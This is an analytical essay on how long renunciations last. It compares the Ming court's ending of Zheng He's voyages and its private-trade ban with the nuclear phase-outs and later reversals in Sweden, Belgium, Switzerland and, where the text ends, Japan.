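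Historians disagree about how big the treasure ships were. The dynasty's official history gives 44 by 18 zhang, which Church (2017), in *Zheng He*, converts to 447 by 183 feet, or about 136 by 56 metres. Yang Wei accepts slightly smaller figures, citing an 11-metre rudder post that archaeologists found at a Nanjing shipyard in 1957 and the shipyard's 210-foot-wide docks. Neither settles the ships' size, because estimating a ship's length from its rudder post requires assuming the hull's proportions, and a wide dock may have held several narrow ships side by side.

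The written figures are also doubtful. Church examines a recent suggestion that they come from a 1597 fantasy novel in which, by Zhang's count, the fleet grew to more than a thousand ships. Witt's annotated bibliography (2015) traces how they entered modern writing through the reformer Liang Qichao, who repeated them as fact in 1905 and compared the treasure ships with the largest steamship of his day. Sixth Tone's *The Forgotten Legacy of China's Greatest Explorer* gives a maximum length of 70 metres, about half the official figure. This is more plausible, but it is also an estimate.

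### Three stops and two restarts

In the spring of 1421 lightning set fire to three halls of the new palace in Beijing, four months after builders had finished the largest of them. The Yongle emperor took the fire as a warning from Heaven and asked his officials for criticism. *The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings* (Siu, 2023) reports that many officials attacked his spending and concentrated on the voyages, probably because condemning his whole programme would have been dangerous. The emperor ordered a halt to the voyages and to the building of sea-going ships. He also imprisoned some of his critics, including Xia Yuanji, the finance minister. The sixth voyage, which was taking foreign ambassadors home, went ahead anyway.

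This suspension lasted less than three years. Early in 1424 the emperor ordered Zheng He to sea again, on a mission historians usually don't count among the seven voyages. The emperor died that summer. His son, the Hongxi emperor, owed his throne to the civil officials and promised in his first decree to end the voyages. He died in 1425. His successor, the Xuande emperor, was closer to his grandfather in temperament. In 1430, immediately after Xia's death, he ordered a seventh voyage. It sailed early in 1431 and returned in 1433 without Zheng He, who seems to have died on the way home.

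The Xuande emperor died in 1435 and left the throne to a boy of eight. The officials who ruled in the boy's name went much further than ordering another stop to the voyages. Within the year they had abolished the post of Commandant of Sea-going Vessels and dismissed its troops. They ordered ships demolished or rebuilt as "fast boats" that could not sail in deep water. They also stopped sending tax grain to Beijing by sea and moved the marines to river transport. They cancelled most official production and purchases of silk, porcelain and ironware, which left little to export, and recalled the eunuchs who had supervised the work.

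The court had usually carried foreign envoys home on its own ships, but it now took them only as far as Malacca and told them to find other vessels. It also limited delegations to the capital, which had sometimes numbered in the hundreds, to fewer than a dozen people. From 1437 Champa, a kingdom in what is now southern Vietnam, could send a mission only once every three years.

The evidence that the ships were broken up is weaker than the evidence for the rest. Siu infers a wide policy from an order that, as he acknowledges, the annals record only for Zhejiang, one coastal province. In Yang Wei's version, officials deliberately left the treasure ships unrepaired, which would have had much the same result because wooden ships don't last long without upkeep. The court also kept some naval forces, including guards to patrol the coast. Wade thinks it kept policing the seas to the south until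 at least the mid-1440s, but his evidence is one entry from 1445 about three Javanese traders whom the Ming had captured on a voyage to Siam.

### Who wanted the voyages to end, and why

Most historians say the voyages ended because of their cost. The Yongle emperor was also building a new capital, rebuilding the Grand Canal, occupying Vietnam and fighting the Mongols, and his government printed so much paper money that prices soared. CCTV's *Connection to the history of Late Imperial China* (2005) adds that the voyages could never pay for themselves, since the emperor gave foreign rulers more than he received from them. Siu disagrees. He calculates that the court sold its imported pepper at a gross profit of 700 to 1,900 per cent, and he thinks the voyages took only a small part of the budget.

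The gross profit on pepper does not show that the voyages made money, because it leaves out the cost of the ships and of feeding 27,000 people for two years. More importantly, the ministries had to find the money for each voyage but had no claim on the proceeds, so even a profitable voyage was a loss to them. The palace and the ministries drew on the same treasuries. Eunuch commanders carried special edicts that allowed them to take money and goods from these treasuries, and when they came home the cargo went into stores that other eunuchs controlled. In 1436 officials had to write an order in the boy emperor's name before they could get three million catties of pepper and sappanwood, about 1,800 tonnes, from the eunuch in charge at Nanjing.

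Siu argues that the dispute was really about control of revenue. The officials feared a precedent under which the emperor would decide what to spend and they would merely raise it. The timing fits this explanation, since the voyages resumed under emperors who dominated the court and stopped under emperors who depended on the officials. But it would fit equally well if the officials had simply been thrifty, or had hated eunuchs. Their other actions are better evidence. In the month they took control in 1435, they demanded accounts from every eunuch office, and soon afterwards they took over the treasuries. In 1436 they gave the emperor a fixed income in silver, and in 1442 they set up a separate state treasury under the Ministry of Revenue. Officials who only wanted to save the cost of the voyages would have had less reason to rebuild the whole system, although thrifty officials might also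 have wanted control of the treasuries.

The Mongol threat only partly explains why officials began dismantling the voyages in 1435. The Yongle emperor led five campaigns against the Mongols in the same years as he was sending out fleets, so the court could evidently attempt both. The great defeat came fourteen years later, in 1449, when the Mongols destroyed a Chinese army at Tumu and captured the emperor. That defeat helps to explain why nobody revived the voyages. The captured emperor, who had been a boy in 1435, had begun to renew overseas contacts. In 1439 he ordered a new sea-going ship for visiting envoys from Bengal, and in the 1440s his court sent envoys to Champa and Sumatra. After Tumu, defence of the north took priority, and later the government spent heavily on the Great Wall.

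Confucian hostility to trade is a weaker explanation, because officials who governed the coastal provinces had the same education as the voyages' critics, yet they asked the court to relax its restrictions on sailing and often took part in smuggling. The critics called the voyages wasteful and distrusted the eunuchs who ran them, and it was easier to object to trade when the palace kept the profits.

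The fire of 1421 therefore mainly gave the emperor's ministers an opportunity to stop voyages they had long opposed. The emperor may well have been frightened, since he invited criticism that he plainly did not enjoy, and he probably would not have suspended the voyages that year without the fire. But the fire had nothing to do with ships, and once his alarm had passed, he sent for Zheng He again. The lasting decision came fourteen years after the fire, in 1435, following a death and a change in who held power. If Siu is right, fear of pirates was also a pretext that year, because officials justified converting the ships as a way to improve coastal defence.

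### Did Liu Daxia burn the records?

Many histories tell a story that an official named Liu Daxia hid Zheng He's sailing directions so that nobody could repeat the voyages. In the 1470s, a eunuch persuaded the emperor to ask the Ministry of War for the directions, but Liu, who worked there, got to them first. The minister had a clerk beaten for failing to find them and made him search for three days. After other officials talked the emperor out of the plan, the minister asked how a file could vanish from the archive. Liu replied that the voyages had cost vast sums and killed tens of thousands of people, and that the papers ought to be destroyed even if they still existed. The minister bowed and predicted that Liu would soon have his job.

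*盜走燒燬鄭和下西洋檔案的罪人是劉大夏？乾隆帝？永樂帝？* (Shi Cunlong 施存龍, 2010), an article on who was to blame for the missing files, traces how the story grew. The earliest version Shi found is in a private collection of notes from about 1530, more than fifty years after the event. A book of about 1574 copied it almost word for word, and its compiler noted a suspiciously similar story about Liu and asked later scholars to look into it. In both versions Liu only hides the papers. The claim that he burned them first appears in about 1617, when the writer Gu Qiyuan reported it as an old tradition and gave no source.

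The similar story about Vietnam has much better support. Both the court annals and the official history record that Liu hid the files on the earlier Vietnam campaign when the eunuch Wang Zhi wanted to invade. Neither mentions him hiding Zheng He's papers, and nor does his tomb inscription, although his admirers would have thought it to his credit. Shi suspects that people turned the Vietnam story into one about Zheng He. The minister's prediction slightly supports Shi's suspicion, because Liu did become minister and storytellers like to add such details afterwards.

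Shi's other arguments vary in strength. He thinks the archive was too large to hide, but the first versions of the story mention only the sailing directions, which may have been a single file. He also points out that a chart of the route survived until the soldier Mao Yuanyi included it in a military encyclopaedia, which he presented to the court in 1628. This shows that somebody kept at least one copy of the chart, but not that the ministry still had the rest of the archive. There was also a real request behind the story. An early draft of the official history records that in 1475 the emperor ordered a search for the route, intending to send treasure ships, and that the ministry let the matter drop.

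Scholars still disagree about whether Liu burned the records. Chinese scholars accepted the burning for much of the twentieth century, and some began to challenge it in print in the early 1990s. Siu and Yang Wei treat the destruction of the records as fact. The evidence supports only that the ministry stalled and that Liu may have hidden a file. There is no good reason to think he burned the archive. The official record of the voyages is certainly poor. Hui Chun-hing (許振興), in *《皇明祖訓》與鄭和下西洋*, a study of the voyages and the founding emperor's instructions to his heirs, finds that Ming official works barely discuss them and get some of their dates wrong. Shi attributes the loss of records mostly to the wars that brought down the dynasty and to centuries of neglect afterwards. Whatever Liu did came some forty years after the last fleet returned, so it cannot have ended the voyages and at most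 made them harder to resume.

### What the court could no longer do

By 1475 the emperor lacked experienced people as well as the missing papers. A sailor who was 18 when the last fleet returned would have been 60. No official had organised a voyage on that scale for over forty years, and the posts that would have allowed one to do so no longer existed. Preparing such a fleet required tacit knowledge, such as how to provision thousands of people for months at sea and keep some two hundred ships together. Ma Huan and Fei Xin, who took part in the expeditions, left accounts that, together with the chart, preserve a good deal about routes and navigation, but these could not replace people who had done the work. Nobody can now say with confidence how long the treasure ships were, let alone how the shipwrights held such large hulls together.

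Ordinary shipbuilding survived. In 1447, twelve years after the dismantling began, the court had a new ship built for envoys from Java. Private yards also kept working, and in 1449 the rebel Huang Xiaoyang gathered more than three hundred sea-going ships and besieged Guangzhou for months. Wade notes that many of the fleets' navigators were foreigners, so some of the navigational skill had never been Chinese. China lost its largest ships and the ability to send a state fleet across the Indian Ocean, but it could still build ships that crossed the South China Sea.

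Dismantling a technology helps a renunciation last because it makes reversal slow and expensive, as the demolition of closed German reactors does. The two earlier stops had left the fleet largely intact. The annals for 1427 still mention 10,000 elite troops who had served in the Western Ocean, the Chinese name for the seas beyond Borneo. When the Xuande emperor wanted a voyage in 1430, his ships sailed within about a year. After 1435, an emperor who wanted a voyage needed new ships, new posts and export goods, as well as money from officials who opposed the voyages. In 1459 a eunuch proposed sending buyers to the Western Ocean, as in earlier reigns, but nothing came of it.

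Emperors twice reversed the decision to stop the voyages during the nine or so years of suspension before 1431, but nobody reversed it in the 209 years between 1435 and the fall of the dynasty. Two reversals in 218 years would be an annual rate of about 0.9%, but that average describes neither period. Dismantling the fleet doesn't fully explain the change, because the officials also gained control of the money in the 1430s and the Mongol threat strengthened their argument after 1449. There was also little outside pressure to resume, since no other state was sending comparable fleets into the Indian Ocean until the Portuguese arrived at the end of the fifteenth century.

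### The ban on private trade

The first Ming emperor introduced the haijin in 1371. It forbade Chinese subjects to travel abroad without permission, build ocean-going junks or trade with foreigners in China, according to *China and the East Asia Maritime Region*. Li Jinming (李金明, 2005), in *鄭和下西洋與中國海洋文化的發展*, an essay on the voyages and China's maritime culture, writes that the emperor had defeated rival warlords on the coast, and their surviving followers had fled to sea and joined Japanese pirates. He wanted to cut them off from supporters on land, so the rule was that not even a plank might go to sea. Foreigners could still trade on official tribute missions, and some could trade under licence.

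The voyages therefore took place under the ban, and in Siu's view they were one reason to enforce it, because the ban protected the court's monopoly. In 1431 the Zhejiang authorities asked the Xuande emperor to let coastal people fish at sea, and he refused. In 1437, with the fleets gone, the court granted a similar request from another coastal region. A fishing boat could easily meet a foreign merchant offshore, and from about this time the court began to uncover gangs of smugglers. Most of the smuggling cases Siu found between 1368 and 1529 involved local officials or military officers, who were supposed to stop it.

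The historian Lin Renchuan thinks the ban was so strict that it drove merchants into illegal trade. Siu thinks the end of the state voyages left a gap in the market, which smugglers filled. The two explanations are compatible, since smuggling requires both customers and a ban. Siu's count of smuggling cases is not enough to choose between them, because it includes only people who were caught, and a rise in cases may partly reflect better policing.

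The court reissued the ban in 1449, 1459 and 1460, at a time of piracy and rebellion on the coast, but it also allowed exceptions. Coastal shipping became legal in Fujian after 1452 and in Zhejiang after 1472, and between the 1490s and the 1510s officials in Guangdong won permission for foreign merchants to trade there. Ch'oe Pu, a Korean official shipwrecked on the Chinese coast in 1488, found merchants regularly travelling abroad and selling foreign goods in public. Sometimes the navy made smuggling easier. *東亞海域漳州時代的發端* (Yang Guozhen 楊國楨, 2002), a history of the sea trade around Zhangzhou in Fujian, describes how the navy withdrew its base from the island of Wuyu to Xiamen, which helped the local sea merchants to flourish. Wuyu later became a market where they traded with the Portuguese.

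In the late 1540s the government tried again to enforce the ban. Its navy destroyed Shuangyu, a smugglers' harbour off Zhejiang, in 1548, and attacked the trade around Wuyu. But violence along the coast grew worse, and the raids peaked in 1555. The Chinese called the raiders wokou, or Japanese pirates, although by then most were Chinese. As CCTV points out, the ban had pushed large numbers of people into smuggling, cost the government tax revenue and increased piracy. Enforcing a ban on something many people do for a living requires honest local enforcers, which the Ming court had seldom had.

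In 1567 the court partly legalised private overseas trade. Fujian's merchants had to sail from one licensed port, Yuegang, an old smuggling centre, and trade with Japan remained illegal. Later governments closed the coast again for a time, and the Qing dynasty, which followed the Ming, lifted its own ban in 1684.

| Policy | Began | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suspension of the state voyages | 1421 | 1424 | Under 3 years |
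| Second suspension | 1424 | 1430 | About 6 years |
| Final end of the state voyages | 1435 | Still in effect when the dynasty fell in 1644 | At least 209 years |
| Haijin, as law | 1371 | 1567, in part | 196 years |
| Haijin, in practice | 1371 | Late 1430s, when smuggling spread | Under 70 years |

The date in the last row is approximate, since smuggling never stopped completely before the 1430s and the government could still crack down a century later. But the ban remained law for well over a hundred years after it stopped controlling trade. The end of the state voyages held much better, partly because a treasure fleet, which needed the resources of the whole empire, was far easier to prevent than a smuggler with a boat and a friendly official.

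China never abandoned the sea. In *Oceans of History, Seas of Change*, Zurndorfer reviews recent research on the period from 1500 to 1630 and rejects the old view that it was a missed opportunity. That view came from studying the state and the land at the expense of merchants. Private traders linked Ming China to ports across South-East and North-East Asia. According to CCTV, Chinese ships continued to dominate South-East Asian commerce until the nineteenth century, and one junk, the Keying, sailed to the United States and England between 1846 and 1848.

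## Nuclear phase-outs with a closing date years ahead

Governments that give up nuclear power have often left the plants running and promised to close them in ten to forty years. The officials who ended the Ming voyages, by contrast, began dismantling the fleet within a year of taking control, while they still had the power to do it. Closing a reactor early wastes money its owner has already spent, because reactors cost a lot to build and comparatively little to run. A distant closing date avoids this. It also lets the government making the promise win over frightened voters or an anti-nuclear coalition partner, and leaves a later government to replace the electricity.

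By the closing date the fear may have weakened, and parliament can save the reactors with a vote because they are still running. Sweden held eight general elections between its decision of 1980 and its deadline of 2010. If each new parliament had a 90% chance of keeping the promise, the chance that all eight would keep it was 43%. The risk of a broken promise probably grew toward the deadline, since a phase-out costs almost nothing in its early years and a great deal at the end. Lasting twenty years is therefore weak evidence that a thirty-year phase-out will be carried out.

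Even a distant closing date changes the default, because reactors then close unless somebody decides to keep them running. Olivier Deleuze, a Green junior minister when Belgium passed its phase-out law in 2003, was counting on this. Elektor's *Nuclear Power in Belgium* says that nobody expected the decision to stand, but Deleuze predicted that the government of 2015 would at least have to take a position.

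### Sweden: a deadline that cost nothing to set

In the early 1970s every party in the Swedish parliament supported a plan for eleven reactors. The Centre Party turned against the plan in 1973, and its leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, became prime minister in 1976 after promising to close all reactors by 1985. According to *Opposition to nuclear power*, by the state-owned power company Vattenfall, he couldn't persuade his coalition partners, and his government collapsed in 1978. After the accident at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, the parties agreed to hold a referendum.

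None of the three options in Sweden's nuclear power referendum of March 1980 was to keep nuclear power permanently. Two of them allowed up to twelve reactors, six of which were unfinished or not yet in service, and promised to phase them out at a pace that protected jobs and welfare. These took 18.9% and 39.1% of the vote, according to Kireev's *Sweden. Nuclear Power Referendum 1980*. The third, which took 38.7%, would have closed the six working reactors within ten years and never started the others.

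The referendum was only advisory, but parliament followed it by setting 2010 as the closing date. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden*, a profile by an industry body, notes that people then expected a reactor to last 25 years. The last two Swedish reactors started up in 1985, so the deadline fell at the end of their expected lives. Sweden doubled its number of reactors while the phase-out policy was in force, and work on one of the last two, Oskarshamn 3, began in May 1980, after the referendum.

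Chernobyl made Sweden's phase-out policy stricter for a while. In 1988 parliament decided to close one reactor at Barsebäck in 1995 and one at Ringhals in 1996, and the energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, called the decision "irrevocable". Industry and the trade unions protested. Bergenäs, in *Sweden Reverses Nuclear Phase-out Policy*, quotes an estimate that an early phase-out would cost more than 200 billion kronor and eliminate 50,000 to 100,000 jobs. In 1991 three parties, including Dahl's Social Democrats, agreed to drop the two dates. Four years later a parliamentary commission concluded that closing every reactor by 2010 was impossible.

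In 1997 parliament abolished the 2010 deadline but ordered the closure of both reactors at Barsebäck, 20 kilometres from Copenhagen. One closed in November 1999 and the other in May 2005. The owner, Sydkraft, challenged the order and obtained a share in the Ringhals plant as compensation. The companies running the other ten reactors upgraded them, and by mid-2014 had added about 1,600 megawatts, more than the 1,200 lost at Barsebäck.

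The phase-out formally ended in June 2010, when parliament, under a centre-right government that included the Centre Party, voted 174 to 172 to repeal it, as DW's *Power on* (2010) reported. The new law allowed up to ten new reactors on existing sites, each replacing an old one. The terms also ruled out public subsidies, according to WISE, an anti-nuclear information service.

Four Swedish reactors then closed, more than had closed under the phase-out. Two closed at Oskarshamn, in 2016 and 2017, and two at Ringhals, in 2019 and 2020. The World Nuclear Association blames the repealed policy, and it is partly right, because the owners complained of a tax on nuclear capacity that dated from the dispute over Barsebäck. However, the centre-right government had itself raised the tax in 2008. The owners also cited low electricity prices and the cost of a cooling system that the regulator required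 from 2020. Parliament had given the owners permission to replace reactors, but this was of little use while the existing ones were losing money.

Five parties agreed in 2016 to abolish the tax. A centre-right government under Ulf Kristersson took office in 2022, and the following year parliament changed its target for electricity from 100% renewable to 100% fossil-free and removed the limits on the number of reactors and on where companies could build them. The government wants the equivalent of ten new reactors by 2045. Regeringskansliet's *Nästa stora steg för ny kärnkraft i Sverige* (2026) announced the government's decision in June 2026 that the state would become part-owner of Videberg Kraft, a company that plans to build three small modular reactors at Ringhals. The state is to hold 60%. Small modular reactors are smaller than conventional ones, and manufacturers hope to build them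 largely in factories. The company expects the first power in the mid-2030s.

These plans survived the election of September 2026. The Centre Party had campaigned for a government led by the Social Democrats, but in November it joined Kristersson instead. Cunnane (2026), in *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus*, quotes the coalition's agreement: "The planned expansion of new nuclear power will continue". In October 2026 no reactor was yet under construction in Sweden.

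### Belgium: extensions that made the last year harder

Belgium's law of 31 January 2003 banned new reactors and limited the seven existing ones to 40 years of operation each. The first closures would come in 2015, twelve years later, and the last in 2025. The Greens had joined the governing coalition and wanted a phase-out.

As the closing dates approached, the government began granting exceptions. In 2012 ministers decided that Tihange 1 could run until 2025, though Doel 1 and 2 would still close in 2015. They put this into law in December 2013, in a form that no later government could change by decree, and WISE quotes them as declaring that the timing "is now final". A year later a new coalition agreed to keep Doel 1 and 2 open until 2025 as well. It had a majority and could pass another law, and World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Belgium* records that parliament did so in June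 2015.

The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, points out that each of these governments kept 2025 as the final date. They could still say the phase-out was intact, but they were making it harder to complete. Under the original schedule, about a third of Belgium's nuclear capacity would have closed in 2025. Giving the three oldest reactors ten more years raised that share to about two-thirds.

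In 2022 the Belgian government abandoned the final closing date and decided to keep the two newest reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, running for another ten years. Parliament approved this in April 2024, then repealed the phase-out altogether on 15 May 2025 by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. According to Climate Change Laws of the World, a database of legislation, the repeal deleted the 2025 deadline and the ban on new reactors, and removed the words for "phase-out" from the old law's title.

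Yet most of the closures went ahead. Doel 3 shut in September 2022, Tihange 2 in January 2023 and Doel 1 in February 2025. S&P Global's *Belgian parliament approves new nuclear capacity, life extensions* (2025) noted that the repeal would not change the dates for Tihange 1 and Doel 2, both due to close later that year. By April 2026 only Doel 4 and Tihange 3 were in service. S&P Global also reported that the vote would keep those two open until 2045, but in 2026 their licences still ran only to 2035.

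Belgium therefore lost five of its seven reactors, two of them after it had formally changed its mind. The main reason is that their owner had planned for closure. Engie, the French group that owns almost 90% of the reactors, had directed its new Belgian investment to renewables and gas since 2021. One of its executives, Vincent Verbeke, said in January 2025 that running the last two beyond 2035 was "unthinkable". An old reactor needs expensive work before it can run for another decade (for Doel 1 the estimate was €600 to 700 million), and no owner will pay for it while the law requires the plant to close. A closing date can therefore stop investment years in advance, and reactors can still close as a result after parliament has repealed it.

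The government responded on 30 April 2026 by signing a letter of intent to buy all of Engie's Belgian nuclear operations. *Belgium seeks nationalization of nuclear power plants* (Turki, 2026) reports that the talks covered all seven reactors, the staff and liabilities such as waste, and that the agreement would suspend the dismantling of the closed plants. The two sides aimed to settle terms by 1 October. *Belgium reopens the nuclear door in high-stakes deal with Engie* (Pacheco) reports that it was unclear how much Belgium would pay.

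### Switzerland: a ban with no closing date

Swiss voters approved a phase-out in 2017, six years after the Fukushima accident, with 58% in favour. The law took effect in 2018 and banned new reactors, but it set no date for closing the existing five. One of them, Mühleberg, has since closed because its owner judged renovation too expensive. According to *Phasing out nuclear power* (de Rougemont and Debiez, 2026), an article by opponents of nuclear power, growth in solar power has largely replaced Mühleberg's 5% share of Swiss electricity. The other four reactors supply about 35%.

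The Swiss ban on new reactors was in trouble within a decade, even though such a ban burdens nobody until the old reactors wear out. Supporters of nuclear power launched a popular initiative called "Stop the Blackout", and the government responded with its own proposal to lift the ban. Parliament backed the government's proposal on 18 June 2026, as Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026) reported. New reactors take so long to plan and build that a country wanting to replace its old ones must decide many years before they close, so the argument about the ban's effects starts then.

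Voters will make the final decision on 28 February 2027. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027* lists the right-wing Swiss People's Party, the centre-right Radical-Liberals and business representatives among the supporters of the government's proposal. The Greens, the Social Democrats, the Liberal Greens and some members of the Centre Party oppose it. If the proposal passes, the ban will have lasted about nine years.

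### When each phase-out ended

All three countries have used nuclear power throughout. The promise to close old reactors and the ban on new ones still count as ending in practice at different points: the promise when its date passed with reactors still in service, and the ban when somebody starts to build a new reactor.

| Country | Formal start | Formal end | Reactors closed so far | Effective end for old reactors | Effective end for new reactors |
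|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1980 | June 2010, after 30 years | 6 of 12 | 2010, with ten still running | Not yet; work last began on one in 1980 |
| Belgium | 2003 | May 2025, after 22 years | 5 of 7 | 2025, with two still in service | Not yet; the newest date from 1985 |
| Switzerland | 2018 | Still in force; vote due in February 2027 | 1 of 5 | None, as the law set no closing date | Not yet |

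Sweden's promise to stop using nuclear power remained official policy for thirty years, but the country never stopped using it. The halt to building has lasted 46 years, including the sixteen since the repeal. The 46-year figure is the least useful measure of how long a renunciation lasts, because high costs would probably have prevented building for much of that time even without a ban.

### What the price shocks of 2022 and 2026 changed

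Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 drove up the price of gas, which raised electricity prices too. The effect on nuclear phase-outs is easiest to see in Belgium. In late 2021 the Belgian government had again agreed to close every reactor by 2025, although it reserved the right to extend two of them if supply looked insecure, according to the energy research company Enerdata. On 18 March 2022 it decided to extend those two. The same coalition, which included the Greens, made both decisions, so a change of government cannot explain the difference. Climate policy and long-term demand cannot explain it either, since neither changed much in three months.

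Even so, the effect of the 2022 shock was limited. Doel 3 and Tihange 2 closed during the crisis because Engie had already started preparing to decommission them. The full repeal came three years later, after an election in which the Greens lost ground and pro-nuclear parties gained. S&P Global thinks voters had become less opposed to nuclear power because of the disruption to fuel supplies and worries that renewables were raising prices and making the grid less stable. If so, the shock helped to change the government, which then changed the law, and we can't say how much the shock and the change of government each contributed to the repeal.

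The shock of 2026 followed the outbreak of war with Iran at the end of February and the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil and gas passes. By April, energy prices in Belgium were 10.6% higher than a year earlier, and the government signed its letter of intent that month. But the shock came too late to have caused the repeals in Sweden and Belgium. Sweden had passed its law on state loans for new reactors in 2025, and the Swiss energy minister was already trying to lift the ban that year. The war mainly gave ministers a better argument for what they already wanted to do. Hürriyet Daily News' *Swedish gov't to take direct stake in new nuclear reactors* quotes the Swedish energy minister, Ebba Busch, as saying that energy had several times become "weaponised". The war may have had more effect in Belgium, by making it easier to justify spending public money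 on closed plants before Engie dismantled them.

Sweden repealed its phase-out in 2010 without a shock of this kind. When the Centre Party's leaders changed their position in 2005, they said that tackling climate change had to come before closing reactors, and they were also worried about rising electricity prices. Hydropower and nuclear power supplied nearly nine-tenths of Swedish electricity, so closing the reactors quickly would probably have meant burning more fossil fuel. Climate policy gave the party a respectable reason to change its position, but the climate argument can't be enough on its own to end a phase-out, because Belgian governments heard it for years and kept confirming their 2025 closing date.

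Rising demand for electricity matters more to Sweden's present plans than it did to the repeal. The Riksdag's account of its 2023 vote, *New nuclear power in Sweden*, gives the main reasons as an expected increase in demand for electricity and the need to replace fossil fuels. In 2024 Sweden exported 33 terawatt-hours more electricity than it imported, about two-thirds of what its reactors produced, so it could have met its current needs with fewer reactors. It was planning for electric industry and transport in the 2030s and 2040s.

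Low electricity prices can also hurt nuclear power, as they did in Sweden around 2015. If prices fall again, Belgium may regret buying Engie's plants, and the Swedish state may have to pay more to support new plants.

### Parties, institutions and reactors already built

The broadest comparison of these reversals is *The Politics of Nuclear Energy in Western Europe* (2017), edited by the political scientists Müller and Thurner. It covers 16 countries over more than sixty years, using case studies and statistical analysis. Its contributors conclude that governments usually change nuclear policy for tactical reasons, and that competition between parties within a country's institutions is a major cause. In the final chapter, *Conclusion*, Müller, Thurner and Schulze find that the large mainstream parties were very willing to change position when they had a chance of entering government. They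 reject the idea that the outcome depends on a contest between pro-growth parties and an opposing camp of Greens and protesters.

The Swedish Centre Party fits this account well. Holmberg and Hedberg (2013), in *Energy Opinion Compared Across Time and Space*, grade each party's policy from 0, for closing all reactors immediately, to 10, for building more. The Centre Party went from 8 to 0 in 1973 and was still at 3 in 2005, but by 2009, after three years in a coalition with pro-nuclear parties, it had reached 6. Its leaders changed their position in 2005 even though, in a survey the year before, 51% of Centre voters wanted to phase out nuclear power and 37% wanted to keep using it. Bergenäs also thinks the party moved partly to join the alliance that won the 2006 election. Concern about climate change may have been sincere too, but it explains the timing much less well.

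Agreements between parties have closed reactors too. In January 2003, 62% of Swedes, including most Social Democrat voters, opposed closing the second reactor at Barsebäck, but a Social Democratic government closed it two years later under its agreement with the Centre and Left parties. MZES's *Comparative Phasing-Out Nuclear Energy*, a summary of the research behind Müller and Thurner's book, calls public opinion an important driver but finds that politicians keep a great deal of autonomy.

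A country's institutions determine how much a bargain between parties can achieve. Sweden's parliament could end the phase-out by a majority of two votes, even though the policy rested on a national referendum, because the referendum wasn't binding. Belgium's coalitions needed only an ordinary law to change their country's phase-out. Swiss voters approved the ban and will decide whether to lift it, so the parties can't settle the matter among themselves. Opponents of nuclear power can therefore lose in parliament and still keep the ban, though this doesn't necessarily make it more durable.

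Past investment also helps to explain why phase-outs fail. In 1980 Sweden had six finished reactors and six more on the way, and by the middle of the decade they supplied nearly half its electricity. Denmark had none when its parliament decided in 1985 to exclude nuclear power from its plans. World Nuclear News reports in *Belgium reverses phase-out policy as Denmark reconsiders nuclear* that forty years passed before two-thirds of Danish members of parliament supported an inquiry into using it. Denmark had no plant owners or workers to lobby for nuclear power, and its parliament has so far agreed only to a study. But past investment does not always prevent a phase-out, since Italy had four nuclear plants and shut them all by 1990.

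### A repealed ban is not a new reactor

Opponents of the reversals argue that repealing a ban will not produce much electricity. De Rougemont and Debiez call the construction of the EPR, a large French reactor design, an industrial and financial failure in France and Britain. They also say that the Italian government had found no investors for the small reactors it wants. In the Swedish debate of 2010, the Green politician Maria Wetterstrand warned that nuclear power was becoming more expensive and that a new reactor in Finland was running late.

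Sweden's experience since then mostly supports them. Vattenfall applied in 2012 to build two replacement reactors, but in 2015 it decided to close two old ones early. In 2025 the Finnish company Fortum, which part-owns Swedish reactors, finished a two-year study and concluded that new ones would not be profitable at market prices unless somebody shared the risk. By then the government had accepted that the state would have to share it. Its 2026 budget assumed 220 billion kronor in loans for new reactors over twelve years, whereas the 2010 repeal had ruled out subsidies. Local opposition also remains. In June 2026 nearly 61% of voters in the municipality of Karlshamn rejected a proposed plant, and the developer withdrew.

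The argument is much weaker against keeping old reactors open. Vattenfall plans to run the five at Forsmark and Ringhals for 80 years instead of 60, at a cost of 40 to 50 billion kronor. Together they have a capacity of about 5,600 megawatts, more than the roughly 5,000 that the state loans are meant to finance. The comparison is not exact, since new reactors should run for longer than the twenty extra years, but it shows why governments that abandon a phase-out usually start with extensions. Reopening a closed reactor is harder. When the Swedish government asked about restarting the two closed reactors at Ringhals, Vattenfall replied that this was neither feasible nor desirable.

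The phase-outs failed because later governments did not keep to them, and companies that want to build reactors face the same risk. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that everyone it consulted about new Swedish reactors named politics as the main risk, particularly a change of majority. The Swedish government has tried to reassure companies by making another reversal expensive. In October 2025 it appointed an investigator to work out what the state should pay if politicians phase out nuclear power again. An interim report in June 2026 proposed a right to compensation when a political decision stops a reactor before it starts operating.

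## Nuclear phase-outs that shut the plants

Sweden and Belgium saved running reactors with a vote, but somebody must inspect a closed plant, repair or rebuild it, and obtain a licence before it can produce electricity again. We might therefore expect a phase-out to last longer when the plants close, and longer still when they are demolished, much as breaking up the Ming fleet made another voyage harder to organise.

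Japan, Taiwan, Germany and Italy have each spent some time with no reactor running, but they differ in what they had left to restart. Japan kept more than half its reactors. Taiwan has two closed plants that its government hopes to reopen, Germany is taking its plants apart, and Italy would have to build new ones. Closing plants could make a phase-out last by making people less willing to reverse it, or merely by making reversal take longer. There is good evidence that it causes delay but much less that it changes minds, and Taiwan's experience suggests that it may not.

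### Japan: a fleet that stopped but stayed intact

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. Japan's 54 reactors had supplied around 30% of its electricity. According to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026), nuclear generation stopped within 14 months while the country changed its safety rules. Japanese reactors have to stop regularly for inspection, and after the accident their owners could not get agreement to restart them. No law ordered the whole fleet to close. Two reactors at the Ohi plant ran from July 2012 to September 2013, and then none ran until August 2015.

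In September 2012 Japan's government, led by the Democratic Party of Japan, announced a strategy to end nuclear power in the 2030s. It limited reactors to 40 years of operation and ruled out new ones, but let existing reactors restart if they met the new safety rules. Business groups objected, and five days later the cabinet agreed only to take the strategy into account. The Liberal Democratic Party won an election that December and dropped the target. Only two reactors were running at the time, but having the rest shut down did not save the plan and may have hurt it, because Japan was paying for extra fuel imports.

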